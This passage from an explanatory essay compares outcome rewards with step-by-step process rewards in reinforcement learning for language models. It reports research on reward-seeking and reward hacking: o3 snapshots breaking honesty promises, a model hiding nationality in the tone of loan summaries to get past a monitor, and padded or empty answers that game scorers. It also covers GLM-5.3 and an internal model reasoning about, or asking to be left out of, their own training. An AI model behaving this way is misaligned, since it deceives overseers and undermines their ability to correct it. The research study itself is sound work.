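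Training on more kinds of task can determine whether a model picks up the habit of asking what the grader wants before it learns the ordinary skills each task needs. Suppose those skills are specific to each environment, but the habit carries over to all of them. With n environments, the habit is reinforced n times as much, while the skills in each environment improve no faster than before. Let p be the fraction of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader. While p is small, it grows at a rate proportional to n·p², so the time the habit takes to become common is proportional to 1/(n·p₀), where p₀ is the starting value of p. For the habit to become common first, n has to exceed some constant divided by p₀. If 100 environments are enough when p₀ is 1%, it takes 1,000 at 0.1% and 10,000 at 0.01%.

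This boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot. The full model allows partial transfer, which is stronger between similar environments, and lets the reward-seeking skill improve too, but its boundary is still close to a straight line. This suggests that an AI model that hardly ever thinks about its grader could still become a reward-seeker if its training is varied enough.

That would be awkward for anyone who favours completion rewards because they are easy to reuse on many tasks, since the variety of tasks was supposed to help the agent generalize. However, the essay warns against taking the details seriously. Its equations sort every attempt into one of two categories and assume that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is also thinking about the grader. The results come from simulating these equations, without training any language model. The equations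 also don't include how late or rare the reward is.

A reader's comment on the essay raises a more basic difficulty, which is that skills other than reward-seeking, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks. Varied training favours any habit that is useful everywhere, including careful reading of the instructions. If the grader checks exactly what the user asked for, thinking about the grader adds nothing to reading the request, and s_R equals s_L. For training to favour reward-seeking, the two must differ on some tasks, for instance because the tests have gaps or the request is vague. The comment also suggests adding a penalty for acquiring skills. This could favour reward-seeking if one general skill replaces many local ones, or count against it if the agent needs the local skills anyway.

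### Whose side a trained model takes

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader acts the same as one that aims to follow its developers' intent whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that prefers one thing and company leaders who prefer the opposite. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whether the model gives more weight to the grader's preference or the leaders'.

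The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a stretch of reinforcement learning that focused on capability, without safety training. In one test, the model promises to be honest and then finds that it can complete its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

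| Snapshot of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards completing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late model already broke its promise in most attempts before it saw any documents, and the first set left that rate about the same. The rate was only 9% when the model believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred the opposite.

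Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless programming style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and company leaders on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied between them. The results changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

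This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, and it counts against any reading of Turner's essay that implies it shouldn't. But it comes from one training run, and nobody varied how sparse the rewards were or how many kinds of task the run included, so the *Physics of RL* prediction about task variety is still untested. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

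Some evidence supports the premise that thinking about the grader earns more reward. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader during training episodes. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The selection argument predicts this effect, although interfering with a network can lower its performance for other reasons.

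A model that thinks about its grader may still guess wrong about what the grader rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study such reasoning, which they call *metagaming*, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI explains that a model may correctly recognize a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that the test rewards following instructions.

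Reward-seeking would also weaken a remedy that works for other proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary that exposes a corner-seeking mouse by searching for mazes where the mouse earns less return than it could. An agent that correctly works out what each maze rewards loses no return in any of them, so the adversary would not expose it even if training were more varied.

### Rewarding good character

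If training can strengthen any trait that earns reward, developers can also reward the traits they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The model improved on several broader tests of alignment.

OpenAI didn't publish the details of its scenarios or data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026). They trained the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS for 100 updates of 512 responses each. The model improved in areas that training hadn't covered and on general tests of alignment, and it became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough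 for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

Samyani and Jozdien used GRPO, so their model learned good habits from the same crude signal that has led other models to cheat. This is good evidence against the idea that outcome rewards lead to bad aims regardless of what behavior they reward. It is weaker evidence that the resulting aims are good, because a reward-seeking model would also do well on an alignment test if it believed that the grader wanted aligned answers. Running Højmark and colleagues' method on these models before and after training would help to distinguish good aims from reward-seeking.

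### Models that think about their own training

An agent that understands training can try to influence which aims it acquires. Byrnes compares this to his own decision never to smoke, which he made to avoid developing a desire for cigarettes. An AI could similarly avoid situations in which reward would change what it wants. Developers would welcome this if the AI's aims were good, but otherwise it would be a serious problem because the AI would be resisting correction.

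*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a released language model that does some of this reasoning. In transcripts of ordinary evaluations, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. The evaluations didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to make the model think about it. OpenAI has since reported similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. In some episodes that model asked for its outputs to be left out of training or for an attempt to get a negative reward.

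Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting aims that it believed its developers shared. The same reasoning could protect bad aims, since training can't correct bad behavior that appears only outside training. Their best guess is that the habit came from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they base this on transcripts of the finished model and haven't tested it on earlier versions.

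Testing it would require measurements during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes trait selection decomposition, a method that estimates how much each of several pressures in training contributes to making a trait more common. Using this method to compare matched runs with outcome rewards and step rewards could show whether the choice of reward affects the aims a model acquires.

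## What is gained and lost by supervising the steps

Most comparisons between step rewards and outcome rewards have measured how well models perform and how they cheat, not which aims they acquire. These comparisons still matter for alignment, because a reward that depends on the steps can penalize a bad method even when the result is good. But someone or something has to judge the steps, and a model can learn to exploit that judge too.

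### Who judges the steps

For language models, the judge is usually a process reward model, which takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. It is trained on solutions with a label on every step. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a common procedure in which human labellers look for the first significant error, then mark the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. An error is significant if the reasoning is wrong, or if the solution can no longer reach the right answer unless that step is revised.

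Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to judge a step by how often a model that continues from it gets the right answer, much as Singh and colleagues did. But Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can recover from a bad step, so this method doesn't show whether the step was right. Yang and colleagues cite work in which such labels were often worse than human ones.

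A stronger language model can also label the steps. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that analyse data, and human experts agreed with 86 of the 100 labels they checked. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses a program to check that each step meets a formal specification. A program is harder to exploit than a neural network, but it checks only what the specification covers.

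Training a process reward model is a classification problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter maths model with one that outputs a single number, then trained the model to predict human labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes another design, in which each step's score is the probability the model assigns to a token meaning "no error". The score of the whole solution is the product of its step scores. Ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60, but if one of them falls to 0.10, the product drops to 0.06. Forty steps at 0.95 give only 0.13, so the product favours short solutions. Many researchers therefore use the lowest step score instead.

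These scores can help a user choose among finished solutions or serve as rewards in training. Training is the harder test of the scorer, because the policy changes in response to errors in the scores.

### Early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared process feedback with outcome feedback on school maths. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but outcome feedback needed fewer labels. To get the reasoning right as well, they needed process feedback or a learned approximation of it. In their best system, 3.4% of the solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. They recommend outcome feedback when the result can be evaluated reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise.

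In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared process and outcome reward models on harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, a dataset called PRM800K. They had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used each reward model to pick one. The process reward model picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome reward model for 72.4%. The most common answer was right for 69.6%.

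Step labels therefore improved the final answers as well as the reasoning. However, Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Collecting good steps without solving the problem

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K. When they used it to pick from 1,024 answers to each competition problem, 62.6% of the picks were right, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. They then used its scores as rewards.

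In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step t is the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_n

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. The made-up scores below show the difference for a solution that starts well and then goes wrong:

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
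|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Lists what is known | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Outlines a plan | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Sets up an equation | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Derives an answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Training on the sum reinforces the early talk and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Each extra planning step would add 0.9, just as each extra lap earned the boat more points. Cheng and colleagues saw their model learn to think about problems without solving them, and training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks was around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5.

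With the minimum step score as the reward, training was stable for over 200 updates and the average rose to 49.3, compared with 48.3 when only right answers were rewarded. On one benchmark, training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many updates.

But a model rewarded on the minimum step score can still gain by leaving steps out, though not by adding them. In the example, a response that ended after the plan would have a minimum of 0.9, higher than that of a correct solution with one step scored 0.2. At update 270, the model began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Happy Birthday". The scorer reads from left to right, so its high scores for these openings could not reflect that nothing followed. Cheng and colleagues eventually saw reward hacking in every run that used step scores alone. DeepSeek-AI left learned scorers out of R1-Zero's training to avoid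 this kind of exploitation, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on them as the main reward.

Adding an outcome reward for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four, the averages were 46.0 with both rewards, 45.4 with step scores alone and 45.3 with outcome rewards alone. The combination also led by 2 to 3 points on two other starting models. This is moderate evidence that combining the rewards produces a better model, but adding the sparse outcome reward clearly delayed or prevented hacking of the dense process reward.

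### Measuring the true quality of the reasons

Researchers usually can't tell how far a process reward is from what they want. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which they can compute this gap exactly. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features such as the tool, its target and the user's level of authorization. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that led to it. Only 124,416 situations are possible, so a program can check them all and find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine the decision.

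The exact reward combines precision P, the share of named features that matter, and recall R, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the model names. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for long explanations and wrong decisions. If three features matter and the model names just those, it scores 1. If it names eight features including those three, P falls to 3/8 and the score falls to about 0.55.

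Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 updates on this reward, and on seven kinds of degraded verifier. They used the exact reward to measure true quality throughout. The model started at 0.731 and ended at these scores (two numbers mean two runs, except for noise):

| Verifier used in training | What it checks or gets wrong | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
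| Exact | Whether the named features are the real reasons | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks whether the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misreads 5% or 30% of features at random | 0.821 at 5%, 0.641 at 30% |
| Coarse | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
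| Outdated | Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Has another model identify the named features | 0.865 |

The model already got the decisions right, so the outcome-only verifier gave full marks almost immediately. Because every attempt then had the same score, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates. The slight fall in true quality is within the margin of error. The outcome reward couldn't improve the model's reasons, though it didn't teach the model to give bad ones here.

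The sufficiency verifier did more damage. Adding features to a sufficient explanation never makes it insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. On new examples, the verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. A flawed reward for reasons can therefore do at least as much harm as not rewarding reasons.

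Other flaws made little difference. The outdated verifier scored many explanations too low, but it usually ranked better ones above worse ones, and a group-relative update depends mostly on that ranking. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, which was 50.4% of the time for the outcome-only verifier, 20.8% for the sufficiency verifier and 4.2% for the outdated verifier. The sufficiency verifier ranked explanations better than the outcome-only verifier did, yet the model trained on it ended up worse, because its mistakes favoured something the model could easily do more of.

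The sufficiency verifier also did harm in all ten runs on a second implementation, and the harm was clear in seven. But the true score in these runs ended only 0.017 to 0.096 below that of a model trained on the exact reward, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Rewarding the steps of a data analysis

Judging steps is harder when an agent has to explore. An agent that guesses the name of a column in a data file may get an error message, learn the right name and carry on. Qiu and colleagues found that existing process reward models often treated such guesses as fatal mistakes. The models also missed code that ran without errors but gave a wrong result. When a 72-billion-parameter model chose among 16 answers to each question on a data-analysis benchmark, it was right 29.1% of the time, while a majority vote was right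 38.0% of the time.

Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller scorer, with 4 billion parameters, that can run code to check an agent's work. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a mistake the agent can correct, and 0 to one the agent can't. It reached 40.9% on the same test.

They then used it to train an agent with GRPO. The reward for each attempt was

R = 0.5 × outcome + 0.5 × average step score

The agent trained on both step scores and outcome rewards reached 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, higher on both than an agent trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only agent's answers became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 updates. The reward kept rising when step scores were added, and the agent became more likely to get at least one of three attempts right.

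The method averages the step scores into one number and gives every token in the attempt the same advantage, so the scores didn't help by identifying which steps deserved credit. The reward still arrives at the end, but it now depends on the steps the agent took. If four attempts all fail with average step scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the agent can learn from the differences, whereas it would learn nothing from an outcome reward.

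The design also limits how far the step scores can mislead the agent. If the scorer's verdict on the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it, so failed attempts always score below 0.5 and successful ones above it. The agent can still raise its score by making its steps look better, but a failed attempt can't outscore a successful one. This result is good evidence for adding process rewards to an outcome reward, but no evidence that they can replace it.

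### Approval in place of consequences

A step can look harmless and still set up a later cheat. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, showed that reinforcement learning can discover such plans even when every step gets its own reward. Their remedy is to stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. Ordinary training chooses an action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) chooses it for

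immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In MONA, the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. Training optimizes only one step ahead, as if the discount factor were zero, so any longer-term planning has to come from the overseer. MONA deliberately changes the best policy, whereas potential-based reward shaping leaves it unchanged even if it is a hack.

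In one experiment, a language model rewrote made-up loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then saw only the rewritten text when deciding whether to accept each application. The researchers built the data so that whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative gave the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality gave it 100%. A model that passed on the nationality without the monitor noticing could therefore raise its accuracy from about 70% to 100%.

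With ordinary training, the model learned to do this through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The right decision in the data was to accept her, and the summary described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, which made rejection the right decision, the summary described her disposable income as extremely low. The monitor gave almost no penalties. To confirm that nationality was affecting decisions, the researchers switched it in other applications without changing the right answers, and the model's performance fell sharply.

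The MONA model had the same monitor and the same reward for correct decisions. It performed about as well as is possible without using nationality, and switching nationalities did not change its performance. A summary with a revealing tone could still have led to a better decision, but MONA did not credit the summary with the reward for that decision, which prevented the code without anyone having to detect it.

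In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. The model was apparently reluctant to mention nationality even before this training. The monitor's score therefore had little effect, whether it rewarded or penalized mentioning nationality, and the difference came from cutting the link between the decision and the summary.

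A second experiment had a model write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary training, it wrote correct tests that were too easy, which made a poor program look good. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. But MONA can't prevent a cheat that fits into one step, such as writing code that recognizes the tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

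### Strategies that an overseer can't foresee

In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to expert players. People recognized only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

Suppose an overseer thinks that a conventional move has a 55% chance of winning and a strange one 30%, but the strange move's true chance is 65%. MONA trains the program to play the conventional move. An outcome reward would favour the strange move once the program had tried it often enough, because that move wins more games.

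Move 37 and the revealing tone of the loan summaries both led to reward only later, in ways an overseer would not have predicted. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so an unexpected winning strategy is a good one. On most other tasks, an unexpected strategy that earns high reward may be exploiting a flaw in the reward. An outcome reward doesn't distinguish these cases. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, so it loses some capability in exchange for better alignment.

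How much capability the agent loses this way depends on the overseer. People can often recognize a good plan that they wouldn't have thought of, so MONA could still produce an agent that outperforms them. The overseer can also take time over a judgement, or ask the agent to explain its plan, although the agent could then win approval with a misleading explanation. The language-model experiments don't measure the loss of capability, because the strategies the MONA models missed in those experiments were hacks.

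Designers can also compromise by letting an agent optimize over a limited number of steps. In a third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when the box went in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. When the researchers let it optimize over many steps, it blocked the camera with one box and then collected points for both. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time did the task as intended. With inaccurate approval, it had to look further ahead to succeed, but it still performed well over a range of horizons without blocking the camera.

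Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought monitoring was probably enough for those.

### Step scores computed from outcomes

It would be convenient to get step scores without an overseer, by working backward from results. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) do this for robots. They keep the completion reward and add a bonus for each step:

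λ · log(share of successful attempts with this step / share of failed attempts with it)

λ scales the bonus, and a cap limits it. If a mouse turned left at a junction in 40% of its successful attempts and 10% of its failed ones, the ratio is 4, and the bonus for turning left is λ log 4, or about 1.39λ. Real robots face too many situations for this kind of counting, so a classifier learns to distinguish steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, and its output provides the ratio.

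Tsao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, any policy that is best with the bonus is also best for the completion reward alone. In simulation, a large pretrained robot model trained with the bonus reached 90% success in about half as many steps as with the completion reward alone. On a physical arm, the method achieved over 80% success on three tasks, two of which the arm failed to learn from completion rewards.

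The same theorem implies that the bonus can't correct a flaw in the completion reward. Suppose half of the mouse's recorded successes came from tripping a faulty cheese sensor. The classifier would treat steps toward the sensor as progress, and the mouse might learn to trip it sooner. The bonus also couldn't distinguish the cheese from the corner without more varied mazes.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive step scores by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Under ideal conditions, they prove, the advantage of an action is proportional to

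log(probability after training / probability before training)

These scores predicted agents' success better than specially trained reward models did. But a cheat would also score highly if training had reinforced it. The coding agent's trick rose from 20% of attempts to almost 99%, while proper repairs fell from 1% to 0.3%, so the trick would score about +1.6 and the repair about −1.2.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of inheritance in the loan task by replacing the overseer's approval with the result that a fixed copy of the model got from each summary. The model being trained again learned to reveal nationality through its tone, even though it was optimizing only one step at a time. The same kind of inheritance may also explain why process reward models gave high scores to flawed reasoning in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*.

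Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, is a partial exception. It trains a verifier, a language model that reasons about a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the outcome is right. The verifier's reward is 1 if this prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. After training on about 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on a 100-point benchmark for finding the first error in a mathematical solution.

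They explain this with a lower bound on how much the verifier's thinking reveals about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Here H measures uncertainty in bits, D is the true outcome, R is what the model can tell before thinking, Pₑ is the verifier's error rate and Y is the true set of step labels. Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, so the first term is 1 bit. With an error rate of 10%, the second term is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels completely determine the outcome, the last term is zero and the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the outcome remain when the step labels are known, this minimum falls to 0.13 bits.

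TIPS seems to work by drawing on what the model already knows about valid reasoning. A model's score rose by 13.9 points when Fan and colleagues let it think before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when they didn't. The outcome reward strengthened an existing skill, which can provide information about the steps beyond what the outcome contains.

The exception is only partial because the reward can also discourage this skill. If two mistakes cancel out and a solution reaches the right answer, a verifier loses reward for predicting a wrong answer because of those mistakes. One weaker model kept getting better at predicting outcomes while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut. The method also helped less on agents' work, where success depends less directly on whether each step is correct. On that work, the best of three trained verifiers found the first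 error 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7% before training.
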